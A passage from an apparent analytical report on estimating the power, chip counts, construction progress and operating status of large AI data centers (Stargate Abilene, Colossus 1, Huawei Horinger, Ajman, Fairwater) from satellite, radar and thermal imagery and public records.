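The best protection against such mistakes is a second estimate based on different evidence. Epoch AI had six estimates for Stargate Abilene. Some came from direct reports of the site's power capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. The site's substations and gas turbines provided further evidence. The developer, Crusoe, had published information about the power capacity and the number of GPUs.

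The six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. This is well below the range's midpoint of about 165 MW, so Epoch AI evidently gave some sources more weight than others.

The highest of the six estimates is 1.4 times the lowest, which is fairly good agreement, but on a campus of eight such buildings the difference would add up to about 400 MW. The six estimates are also not fully independent. For example, if a developer's statements supply both a power figure and a chip count, an exaggeration in its plans could raise two of the estimates.

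Colossus 1's power capacity is simpler to estimate from its substations. The Memphis utility's annotated picture lists 8 MW for the northeastern substation and 150 MW for the northwestern one. The Federation of American Scientists assumed about 150 MW for the third because it is similar in size to the northwestern one. Together, the three would provide about 308 MW.

In May 2025 the utility said that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 142 MW from the new northwestern substation and 8 MW from the older one. It also said that another substation was under construction to supply a further 150 MW, which would bring the total to 300 MW. The inference about the third substation was therefore correct, and the 8 MW error came from the utility's earlier figure for the second.

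This test was easy because the analyst could compare the third substation with one of publicly known capacity that the same utility had built for the same customer at about the same time. There is no general rule for converting a substation's area into megawatts, since two lots of equal size can contain transformers with very different ratings. The image also dates from October 2025, five months after the utility's statement, so the correct value was already known when the analyst made the estimate.

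The substations considerably narrow the cooling model's range of 200 to 500 MW, but they show only how much power the grid can deliver. Colossus 1 also had gas turbines, so its total supply could be higher.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

In Omaha and Memphis, local records helped analysts check what they saw, but such records are harder to obtain in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's November study of a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. The study relied mainly on the cooling model and high-resolution images, along with a few public statements.

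The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the northern zone, an image from August 2026 shows one building with three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and another with no visible cooling equipment. Buildings in the southern zone have many more cooling units. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the northern buildings were probably not just waiting for more to be delivered. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips, which would need much more cooling.

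That left four buildings with dense cooling, two in the south and two in the west, with a modeled total IT power of 286 MW. Excluding the northern zone is reasonable, but the estimate would miss any AI servers there.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's page in the database, gives only 216 MW for the same four buildings, apparently because Epoch AI multiplies capacity by the share of racks in use. It puts that share at about 76 percent, and 76 percent of 286 MW is 217 MW. The share is a reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone that contains other companies' data centers, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. Epoch AI's current estimate is 170 MW for three of the buildings, because it does not expect the fourth to open until December 2026.

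According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article about the study, Epoch AI checked its result of 286 MW against the capacity of the substation, 304 MW, and of the backup generators, 230 MW. The result falls between the two, which is encouraging, but the article doesn't specify whether Epoch AI had already converted these capacities to IT power. If the substation can deliver only 304 MW to the whole facility, it could support about 217 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, and the four buildings could not run at the capacity that their cooling suggests.

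The number of chips is even less certain, because nobody outside the company appears to have counted them. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. On this basis, the three operating buildings have about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100e.

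The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, almost a factor of four. Errors in cooling capacity, rack occupancy and chip type all contribute to this range. Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei could have supplied so many chips, and found that the site would have needed about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. This makes the estimate plausible, but the check is not independent, because they used the same sales data to decide which chips to assume.

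The Horinger study shows that analysts can still use the method to distinguish a site of a few hundred megawatts from a one-gigawatt site without American-style permits. They mostly lose information about a site's future and a way to catch errors. Epoch AI regards permits as one of the most reliable sources on planned expansion, and their absence matters most where construction has not started.

### Why equal power can mean unequal computing capacity

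Horinger has 72 percent as much IT power as Google's site in Omaha but only 41 percent as much computing capacity. The table below shows how much the ratio of computing capacity to IT power varies, even within one campus. It includes a second Chinese site, from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), which Epoch AI also had to estimate from images and chip availability. The last column is calculated by division.

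| Site or building | Opened (estimated) | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, Building 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha, Building 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| Omaha, Building 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| Omaha, all three | 2024–2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger, three buildings | 2025–2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
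| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | — | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |

The three Omaha buildings have the same estimated power, but the newest has almost three times the computing capacity of the oldest. The difference comes entirely from the chips that Epoch AI assumes Google had available when each building opened. Epoch AI expects a fifth building in July 2028 and projects that it will provide about 400,000 H100e from another 79 MW, ten times as much as the first. An analyst who knew a building's exact power but had the wrong opening date could therefore badly misjudge its computing capacity. Google could also replace the chips in an old building without any visible change to its cooling.

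Horinger's low ratio of H100e to megawatts reflects Huawei's less efficient chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia's GB200 system delivers 2.3 times as much performance per watt as Huawei's comparable 910C system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. This is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's figures for whole sites, in which Stargate Abilene has about 2.6 times as many H100e per megawatt as Horinger.

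Newer chips do not always raise the ratio of computing capacity to power. Huawei reportedly plans to use its Ascend 950 in another building at Horinger. Epoch AI expects the building to open in February 2028 and add 135 MW of IT power but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt, little more than half the current ratio.

Power estimates are a poor basis for comparing two countries' computing capacity unless the analyst also knows which chips each country can buy or make. In Huawei's case, export controls and sales estimates narrow down which chips it could be using. Cooling equipment would not reveal whether a company had secretly acquired Nvidia chips.

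### Installed capacity and actual use

Everything the method measures is capacity. The cooling model estimates how much heat the equipment could remove, and the chip model estimates how fast the chips could run at their theoretical peak. A site can fall short of its installed capacity for several reasons, and Epoch AI's figures for Horinger make it possible to follow some of them in order:

- The cooling on the four dense buildings could support 286 MW of IT power.
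- If 76 percent of the racks are in use, the four buildings need at most about 216 MW.
- The three buildings that have opened account for 170 MW of that.
- If their average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, as is typical, they draw between 102 and 136 MW.

The final range is less than half the initial figure, although none of the steps involves an error in counting or measuring the cooling equipment. Only the third step uses evidence that the buildings are running. The second uses a regional average, and the fourth uses a rule of thumb from other data centers.

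Capacity is sometimes more useful to know than actual use. A grid operator has to prepare for the highest load a site could impose, and a government worried about a rival's future models may care more about what a site could do than about what it did last month. But capacity gives only an upper limit on how much training has taken place. Even a site running at full power may not be working on a single large model, because operators can divide a data center among several users or run many jobs on it at once (Epoch AI, 2026).

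## Following construction through a series of images

Large AI data centers are most visible during construction. Over one to three years, a field turns into bare earth, then concrete, then a steel frame and a closed roof with machinery around it. Most of these changes are large enough to appear even in free images. Once the site is running, optical images show little that is new. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the remaining signs of activity may be parked vehicles, which only indicate that staff are probably there. An analyst who learns of a site late can often reconstruct its history from archived images, which are easier to obtain than new ones.

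### The stages and how long they take

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages. The table below adds the sign of each stage and example timings from sites in this section. Some of the resolutions are estimates based on object size.

| Stage | Sign from above | Resolution needed | Example of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare earth, fences, storage containers | 10 m | Start of the clock in most build times |
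| Laying out the halls | Leveled pads, new roads, outline of the site | 10 m for the outline | Ajman: five months after the first construction yards |
| Foundations | Dark base layer, then pale concrete | 1 m or finer | Ajman: unfinished six months after groundbreaking |
| Steel framing | Thin lines and their shadows on the concrete | 50 cm | Fairwater, Building 2: under way within four months of an image that showed only the foundation |
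| Roofing | Large, even, usually pale rectangle | 10 m | Abilene, Building 1: shell complete six to seven months after clearing |
| Cladding | Closed walls, visible only at an angle | 50 cm | No separate figure |
| Cooling and substation | Rows of chillers or towers; transformers and steel frames | 50 cm, or 30 cm for small fans | Abilene, Building 4: up to six months after the roof |
| Commissioning | Construction vehicles leave and staff cars arrive | 50 cm | Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4: about two months after they looked complete |

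Builders don't always follow this order, and the buildings on one campus are often at different stages. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* describes two buildings with about half of their roofs in place and a third building with half of its foundation in place.

Epoch AI counts build times from the first visible clearing or construction, which it confirms with images or local permits. When it has no better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. This allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI moves its estimated start date later.

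The default would have given dates several months too early for the first buildings at Stargate Abilene. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, dates completion of the first building's shell to December 2024, about nine months before the building was fully operational. Building 4 had a finished roof by late September 2025 but probably didn't start operating until eight months later.

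Construction times for whole campuses vary even more. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. These figures include forecasts, and the shortest was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects that were due to open in 2025. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, found that the median build time had fallen by five months and that large sites no longer took longer than small ones. The fastest was a Meta project that put computers in fabric tents, and its first structures appeared eight weeks after clearing began. But these build times only describe projects that start. Nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, were supposed to open in 2026, but by April SynMax considered only about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, likely to do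 so.

### Comparing Ajman with its owner's announcements

The Federation of American Scientists used a series of images to check what a company said about its own site. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, planned a 100 MW facility in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The images and announcements run as follows:

- **3 May 2024:** An image shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. Khazna had not yet announced the site.
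- **14 October 2024:** A free Sentinel-2 image shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground. The next day, Khazna announced that it had broken ground.
- **16 November 2024:** A sharper image shows that the dark line was the beginning of a paved road.
- **3 April 2025:** The foundations are incomplete, with large stretches of bare ground in the east.
- **21 April 2025:** Khazna reports that the "steel structures" are complete.
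- **28 May and 10 June 2025:** Pale material, probably concrete slabs, covers parts of the dark base layer.
- **22 August 2025:** Thin metal supports stand on much of the foundation, but its eastern end is still exposed.
- **13 November 2025:** Another Sentinel-2 image shows that the roof is well advanced.

The images confirm the date of the groundbreaking almost to the day. They also show that construction was behind the first schedule, which had the facility operating by the third quarter of 2025. In August, the main building did not yet have a complete frame.

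The claim about steel is harder to judge. The Federation's analyst argues that the frame could not have been finished in April, because an image from 3 April shows incomplete foundations. That image was taken 18 days before the claim, so the August image is stronger evidence. If "steel structures" means the frame of the whole building, Khazna made the claim at least four months too early. But the analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else, such as one part of the building, or steel that had been made in a factory but not yet put up. Satellite images could not test a claim about steel in a factory.

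The analyst suggests that the announcement was optimistic or timed to make the project look further ahead than it was. But in the same month, Khazna postponed completion of its "initial project phase" by about a year, to December 2026. A company that only wanted to look fast would probably not have volunteered that delay. The new date is also realistic, since it falls 26 months after the groundbreaking, within the 18 to 30 months that data centers typically take from concept to commissioning.

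Fermi, a developer in Amarillo, Texas, said on its website that the initial phase of construction was complete, but Cleanview found from satellite images that the company had not started its first buildings. Fermi could have counted earthworks as the initial phase. People who write contracts or international agreements could avoid disputes over such terms by defining milestones that a satellite can record, such as a closed roof.

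Based on its images, SynMax also suspected delays at about 40 percent of the AI data centers it followed, although the companies denied them, Tom's Hardware reported. One of these sites was a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle was to deliver in the second half of 2026. By early April, builders had cleared only six plots, and only one showed signs of further work. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic.

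### Eight buildings at Abilene

Stargate Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power, so an analyst can use the finished ones as a guide to the rest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first clearing to 31 May 2024. By 28 June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers and looked nearly finished.

An image from 26 September 2025 shows several stages of construction at once. Many cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a complete roof. Epoch AI concluded that Building 1 was fully operational, 16 months after clearing began. Four days after the image was taken, the developer announced that the first phase was live. This supported Epoch AI's conclusion, although the developer didn't say whether both of the first two buildings were running at full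 capacity.

By 24 March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 also looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI had nevertheless expected about 600 MW to be available by 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which implied that only Buildings 1 and 2 were running. Epoch AI then moved its estimate for the next two buildings to late May, according to its *Changelog*. The parked cars were a better clue than the finished exteriors, though probably only because the analysts could compare neighboring buildings.

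In September, Oracle said that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, but it gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates that they opened on 1 November, because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Building 3 took another seven months to open. This assumes that Building 3 opened in April. Epoch AI's revised date of 23 May would move the estimate to about 18 November. About 206 MW of the 824 MW that Epoch AI lists for the site therefore depends on an extrapolation from one building to another.

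The delay also kept the site's total power below forecast. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. At 147 MW per building, the six buildings that Oracle had delivered by September needed only about 882 MW.

### The pause at Fairwater

A series of images can reveal an interruption in construction but not its cause, as at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. In January 2025, Microsoft confirmed that it had paused early work on the second phase. DCD, a trade news site, reported that work had stopped on plots of 115 and 791 acres but continued on a third plot of 215 acres. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* identifies the halted areas as 3A and 2.

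In a single image, a halted construction site can look the same as one where workers have the day off. To identify a halt, an analyst needs several images in which the ground and equipment don't change, and even then the builders might be waiting for materials or better weather. In this case, Microsoft said it had paused work to review the project's scope and recent changes in technology that might affect the design.

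The result of the review was visible by 15 May 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that builders had by then replaced the earlier grading in Area 2 with grading for nine buildings. Microsoft had also committed an extra $4 billion to the complex, according to Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre*. The earlier grading was good evidence that Microsoft intended to build, but poor evidence of the eventual design.

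The change also pushed back the forecast completion date. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the whole site to be operational by September 2027. It now estimates May 2028, assuming construction takes two years from the new grading. The first building at Fairwater took 33 months from clearing to operation, and at that pace the site would be completed in February 2029. At Abilene's pace of 16 months, it would be completed in September 2027, matching the earlier forecast.

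### What disappears under the roof

Images taken before the roof goes on can show parts of a building that the roof later hides. They may show the rows of racks, but the Federation of American Scientists did not try to count rows at Ajman, even though it had four images from the relevant months. Marks on a concrete floor that look like rack rows could instead belong to columns, walls or pipes, so this way of counting rows still needs to be tested on a building whose layout is known.

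A data center's open floor is visible from above only briefly during construction. At Fairwater, Building 2 had a foundation in September 2025, a partial steel frame in January 2026 and an almost complete shell in May, so an analyst would have had at most a few months to buy a sharp image of it. Such images should also show trenches for cables and cooling pipes, and perhaps the transformers of an indoor substation before its walls and roof cover them.

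Work on the electricity supply can reveal a project's scale before its buildings do. At Fairwater, the substation for Building 2 was complete when the building was still a foundation, about 17 months before Epoch AI expects the building to operate. At Abilene, a second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, was under construction when only the first building was running. The substation's size indicated that the developer planned a campus far larger than the first phase.

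A substation can also be older than the project. Abilene's first substation dates from 2022, two years before the land clearing, and the builders expanded it to 200 MW in 2024. Epoch AI reports that another Stargate site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is likely to use the substation of an existing Foxconn plant. An analyst who waited for new grid construction there could miss the start of the project.

A finished substation may not supply enough power for the buildings it serves. Epoch AI considers Abilene's 200 MW substation large enough for the first two buildings, but it also estimates their capacity at 147 MW each, so they would need 294 MW at full load. The on-site gas turbines could have covered the difference, or the buildings may have drawn less than their full capacity.

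### Gaps between images

An analyst can only date a change to the interval between the last image without it and the first image with it. At Fairwater, the steel frame of Building 2 appeared during the 124 days between two high-resolution images. Epoch AI describes high-resolution images as sporadic, while low-resolution ones are available about every three days if the weather allows. Free low-resolution images can therefore narrow down when builders cleared the land or closed a roof, but not when they installed the chillers.

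Clouds lengthen the intervals between usable images. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) demonstrates a tool that picks a Sentinel-2 image with little cloud from a 30-day window, and uses before-and-after images of an Amazon site taken a year apart. If a satellite passes every five days and clouds hide the site on 70 percent of passes, the chance that all six passes in 30 days fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. The risk is higher in a rainy season, because cloudy days tend to follow one another. Ajman's desert location made it an easy place for this kind of study.

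Price limits how many high-resolution images analysts can buy. At $500 to $3,000 each, monthly images of one 16-month project would cost between $8,000 and $48,000. Epoch AI lists five high-resolution images for Abilene and three for Fairwater. Analysts who rely on archives pay less, but they depend on somebody having ordered an image at the right time.

### When companies or governments withhold images

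Customers can also lose access to images that satellites have already taken. In March 2025, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images on a government portal. A year later, a wider restriction affected ordinary customers.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, delayed new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days, and then by two weeks. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Vantor had also introduced controls on images of parts of the Middle East. Vantor said such controls could limit who may order new images or buy old ones. Both companies denied that a government had ordered the restrictions.

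On 4 April 2026, Planet announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region, which included the Gulf states and therefore Ajman. Planet said the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so (Shakil, 2026). AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) adds that the policy applied retroactively from 9 March, with exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest.

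It is unclear how much of this restriction remains. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a November New York Times video that still describes restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf. Planet may have restored only some of its images, or the video may partly describe earlier rules.

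When tracking construction, the length of a delay in releasing satellite images matters more than whether there is one. A two-week delay makes little difference for a project that takes 16 months. An indefinite ban on releasing images could hide the installation of cooling equipment until after a building opens, although a company that keeps taking images could release them later. If no satellite photographed a stage of construction, there will be no satellite images of it to release.

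Other suppliers reduce the damage from American restrictions on imagery. The law that allows these restrictions covers companies with headquarters in the United States, while the Ajman study used images from Airbus, a European company, and from ESA. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how The Washington Post checked 109 satellite images published by Iranian media against Sentinel-2. Sentinel-2's free images would still show a new roof in Ajman, but they are too coarse to count the chillers beside it.

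### What radar adds

Radar can fill the gaps that cloud and darkness leave in a series of images. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar as a subject for future research on data centers, so its value for tracking their construction is inferred from how radar generally responds to ground and buildings.

Smooth, leveled ground reflects most of a slanted radar pulse away from the satellite and appears dark. A steel frame or a wall sends much more back, because the pulse can bounce off the ground and then off the upright surface toward the satellite. A large building site should therefore first darken and then brighten as the frame rises. A smooth, flat roof is less distinct because it also reflects the pulse away.

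Analysts can also compare the phase of the echoes (their position within the wave cycle) from two passes along the same orbit. If the surface has not changed, the phases at neighboring points keep the same pattern, and the two images have high coherence. Digging or moving material disturbs the pattern and lowers the coherence. Construction should stand out most clearly in a desert such as Ajman's, where undisturbed ground changes little between passes. In farmland or forest, growing plants and moving leaves lower the coherence even before construction begins.

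Coherence could also help detect a pause in construction. Bare ground that stays coherent over several passes suggests the machines have stopped, while renewed work would lower the coherence again. Rain and snow can also lower coherence, so an analyst would compare the site with undisturbed ground nearby.

Sentinel-1's pixels are too coarse to show individual chillers or generators, and a warehouse frame produces much the same echoes as a data hall. Commercial radar satellites can resolve objects smaller than a meter, but their images are harder to interpret than photographs because metal edges produce bright streaks and tall structures appear to lean toward the sensor. Radar is therefore most useful for dating changes at a site that an analyst has already identified by other means.

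## Telling from heat whether a facility is running

Optical and radar images can show that a data center is finished, but not that it is working. At Stargate Abilene in March 2026, four buildings looked complete, but apparently only two were running. Thermal images should help because working computers give off heat. They can show that equipment is warm, but are a poor guide to how many megawatts it handles.

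### What a thermal camera records

Surfaces emit more infrared radiation as they get warmer, so software can convert a thermal camera's measurements into temperatures. The camera detects only outer surfaces and can't see inside buildings, despite headlines claiming that satellites can.

Converting measured radiation to temperature depends on emissivity, the share of the theoretical maximum radiation that a material emits. Concrete, paint and plants generally have an emissivity above 0.9. Bare metal can be below 0.3, and it mostly reflects the sky. For example, a steel duct might be at 37°C with an emissivity of 0.3, under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23°C. Software that assumed an emissivity of 1 would put the duct at about −1°C, so working equipment can look cold.

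Radiation also carries away very little of a data center's heat. A surface warmer than its surroundings emits this much extra, in watts:

- Extra radiation = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × (T₁⁴ − T₂⁴)

T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the surface and its surroundings in kelvins, and the area is in square meters. If 20,000 square meters of cooling equipment with an emissivity of 1 is at 310 K (37°C) and its surroundings are at 300 K, the equipment radiates about 1.3 MW more than it would at the temperature of its surroundings. For a site that draws 100 MW, that is little more than 1 percent of the heat the site produces.

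Nearly all the remaining heat leaves as warm air or water vapor. Arizona State University researchers measured air from air-cooled condensers at 8 to 14°C warmer than the surrounding air, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). At a rise of 10°C, removing 100 MW of heat takes about 8,300 cubic meters of air per second. Thermal cameras record the coils, fans and casings that this air has warmed. They barely detect the air itself, because they work at wavelengths where clear air is nearly transparent.

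An analyst cannot determine the load from the temperature of those parts without knowing the fan speed, because the heat removed depends on both the temperature rise and the airflow. If the load falls from 100 to 50 MW and the fans move half as much air, the air still comes out 10°C warmer than it went in, and the equipment looks much the same.

### How pixels dilute a warm spot

When a warm object fills only part of a pixel, the image shows roughly an average:

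- Apparent warming ≈ temperature difference × share of the pixel that is warm

A Landsat thermal pixel 100 m wide covers 10,000 square meters. If 1,000 square meters of chillers are 10°C warmer than the rest, the pixel looks only 1°C warmer. But 500 square meters of dark roof warmed 20°C by the sun would have the same effect. In a HotSat-2 image with 3.5 m pixels, the same chillers would cover about 80 pixels and keep most of their contrast. A single chiller, commonly a little over 2 m wide, would still be narrower than a pixel.

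Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* that satellite readings of urban surface temperature can be off by 3 to 5°C or more. They attribute these errors to uncertain emissivity, the atmosphere and the angle of view. A rise of 1°C in one Landsat pixel is therefore weak evidence by itself that a facility is running. Comparing neighboring buildings in the same image works better, since the atmosphere affects them about equally.

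### Which equipment gets warm

The table below gives the heat signs to expect from ordinary engineering practice. They are not measurements from a sample of data centers.

| Equipment | Source of heat | Likely appearance when the site runs | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Warm water and moist air | Warm fan openings at night, sometimes cooler than nearby roofs on a sunny day | Taking a cool tower for an idle one |
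| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerant coils and outgoing air | Warm rows, often about 10°C above the air | Reading a load from the temperature |
| Data hall roof | Mostly sunlight | Little difference between a busy and an idle hall | Taking a sun-heated roof for waste heat |
| Transformer | Electrical losses, often around 0.5 percent of the power | Small, distinct warm spots | Overlooking that it stays warm without a load |
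| Backup generator | Heater that keeps the engine ready to start | Slightly warm while switched off | Taking a warm generator for a running one |

The roof is the largest of these but the least useful, because it is insulated and the computers' heat leaves through the cooling system.

Transformers respond more directly to the load. Part of their heat comes from current in the windings. This part rises with the square of the current, so at half load it is a quarter of its full-load value. An analyst with thermal images taken at several known loads could perhaps estimate the load roughly from a transformer's temperature. Without such images, wind and the transformer's cooling fans make the estimate uncertain.

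Counting warm cooling units can overstate how much of a site's capacity is in use. An operator that needs only three of seven towers, as Google may in Omaha, might run all seven with slower fans. All seven could then be warm at less than half of their capacity. Running more fans slowly saves power because a fan's power consumption falls with about the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed while using about a quarter of the electricity.

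### When to take the image

The best time to take a thermal image is usually late at night, after roofs and pavement have lost most of the heat they gained during the day. Zhan and colleagues report that in daytime some surfaces are 20 to 30°C hotter than the air, which could easily hide the warmth of a chiller. At night, surfaces often fall slightly below air temperature. Daylight is a particular problem for mid-infrared cameras, such as the one on SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, because they also pick up reflected sunlight. Landsat normally passes in mid-morning, so most of its free images are taken at a poor time.

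In cold weather, an analyst can also mistake a fully loaded site for an idle one, because some sites cool their water with outside air and switch off the chillers' compressors. A summer night is a better test, since the operator has fewer ways to avoid running the compressors.

Comparing thermal images of the same equipment, taken at a similar hour and in similar weather, cancels out much of the emissivity error because the materials stay the same. At Abilene, an analyst could have used the two working buildings as a reference for the two that only looked finished. But HotSat-2 did not reach orbit until six days after the optical image of all four was taken.

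Even a clear change from cold to warm does not prove that the computers have started. Before a data center opens, engineers commonly test its power and cooling systems with load banks, which are large electric heaters. These tests warm the chillers and transformers even if the racks are empty. Several warm nights over a month or two would be stronger evidence of normal operation than a single warm night.

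More satellites would make such a series easier to obtain. SatVu plans eight satellites and up to 20 visits a day, and Hydrosat (2026) has announced Osiris, a group of thermal satellites that would provide daily coverage. Clouds would still block their view. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises oversight that works "regardless of weather", which is wrong for any thermal camera above the clouds.

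### Vapor plumes and melted snow

A plume above a cooling tower is one sign of operation that ordinary optical images can show. The tower blows out warm, moist air, and some of the vapor condenses into visible droplets if the outside air cools it enough.

Suppose the outgoing air is saturated at 30°C, with about 27 grams of vapor per kilogram, and mixes with an equal amount of winter air at 0°C that contains 3 grams. The mixture would be about 15°C and contain 15 grams, but air at that temperature can hold only about 11. The excess condenses into a white cloud. If the outgoing air mixed instead with an equal amount of dry summer air at 35°C, the mixture would contain about 17 grams and could hold more than 30, so nothing would condense.

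A visible vapor plume shows that a cooling tower is rejecting heat, but a working tower may have no visible plume in warm or dry weather. The plume's size depends on wind and humidity as well as load. Air-cooled chillers produce no vapor, and some cooling towers include equipment to suppress plumes. A large plume can also hide the fans an analyst wants to count.

Analysts looked for signs of heat at nuclear sites before they did so at data centers. They watched for steam from the cooling tower at North Korea's Yongbyon reactor until the country demolished the tower in 2008. They also look for roofs where snow has melted earlier than on neighboring buildings. On a well-insulated data hall, snow would be more likely to melt around the cooling equipment than across the whole roof.

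### What SatVu and drones have shown

SatVu's main evidence about computing sites is a single image of the cryptocurrency mine at Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that the image shows which sections are active and which are dormant. The claim is plausible because the image has a resolution of 3.5 m and lets an analyst compare similar equipment on one campus. But the article cites no electricity records or other independent check.

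SatVu also described the data as near-real-time, but the image was at least two years old when Lagonsin wrote about it in January 2026. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* says the image came from HotSat-1, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* says that satellite worked only from June to December 2023.

SatVu's broader claims exceed what the image shows. The company describes changes in heat as "objective, timestamped proof" that a site has begun operating, and suggests that investors can compare a company's stated capacity with its thermal activity. It also treats a hotter campus as less efficient, although the campus might just be busier. It gives no error rates or comparisons with metered power to support these uses.

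Rockdale would be a good place for a proper test of whether thermal images show that a facility is running. Bitcoin miners in Texas often shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, so a researcher could compare images of the same equipment on and off, using the operator's power records to confirm when it was running. ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1* invites scientists to use the satellite's archive, which could help if it has enough images of the site. The archive can't be used to test the newest AI campuses because it ends before construction at Abilene began.

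SatVu does not appear to have published a HotSat-2 image of an AI data center yet. The satellite's first images show refineries and a gas plant, and SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* also mentions a fuel and chemical complex in South Africa.

SatVu's best example of detecting a start is the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba. The company says it imaged the refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the first products made from domestic crude. But it released the image on 7 May, after the announcement, so it did not publicly predict it. A refinery is also easier to detect running than a data center because its furnaces are far hotter than a data center's chillers.

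SatVu said in ADS Group's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* that only thermal data can give a "definitive answer" about capacity utilization. Its chief executive, Anthony Baker, was more careful in Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*, describing the data as designed for expert analysts to use, often alongside other sources.

The closest thing to an independent trial concerns nuclear sites. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes how Stanford researchers combined HotSat-1 images with optical images and open sources, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operational. This supports using thermal images to judge whether a known facility is on, but it does not test whether they can measure a data center's load.

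Drones provide much finer detail. If a camera with 640 pixels across and a 30-degree field of view looks straight down from 100 m, each pixel covers about 8 cm. A chiller fan 90 cm wide then spans about 11 pixels, enough to tell a warm fan from a cold one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to identify cooling equipment, which is easier than measuring its load. Campaigners in Memphis have used aerial thermal images to look for running gas turbines, which are much hotter than cooling equipment.

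### Warmer land around data centers

If data centers noticeably warmed the land around them, even coarse, free images might reveal which ones were running. In *The data heat island effect*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such warming. They used surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors on a 500 m grid from 2004 to 2024.

They began with more than 11,000 data center locations and kept 8,472 outside dense cities. Removing outliers and other problematic data left 6,733 data points. After correcting for the seasons, they calculated for each site:

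- Warming at opening = temperature in the opening month − average temperature over the preceding months

The average increase was 2.07°C with a five-year baseline, and increases at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. Changing the baseline to one year or ten hardly affected the average, so gradual climate warming cannot explain much of the increase. Marinoni and colleagues also found an increase of 1°C as far as 4.5 km away, and estimated that 343 million people lived within 10 km of the sites.

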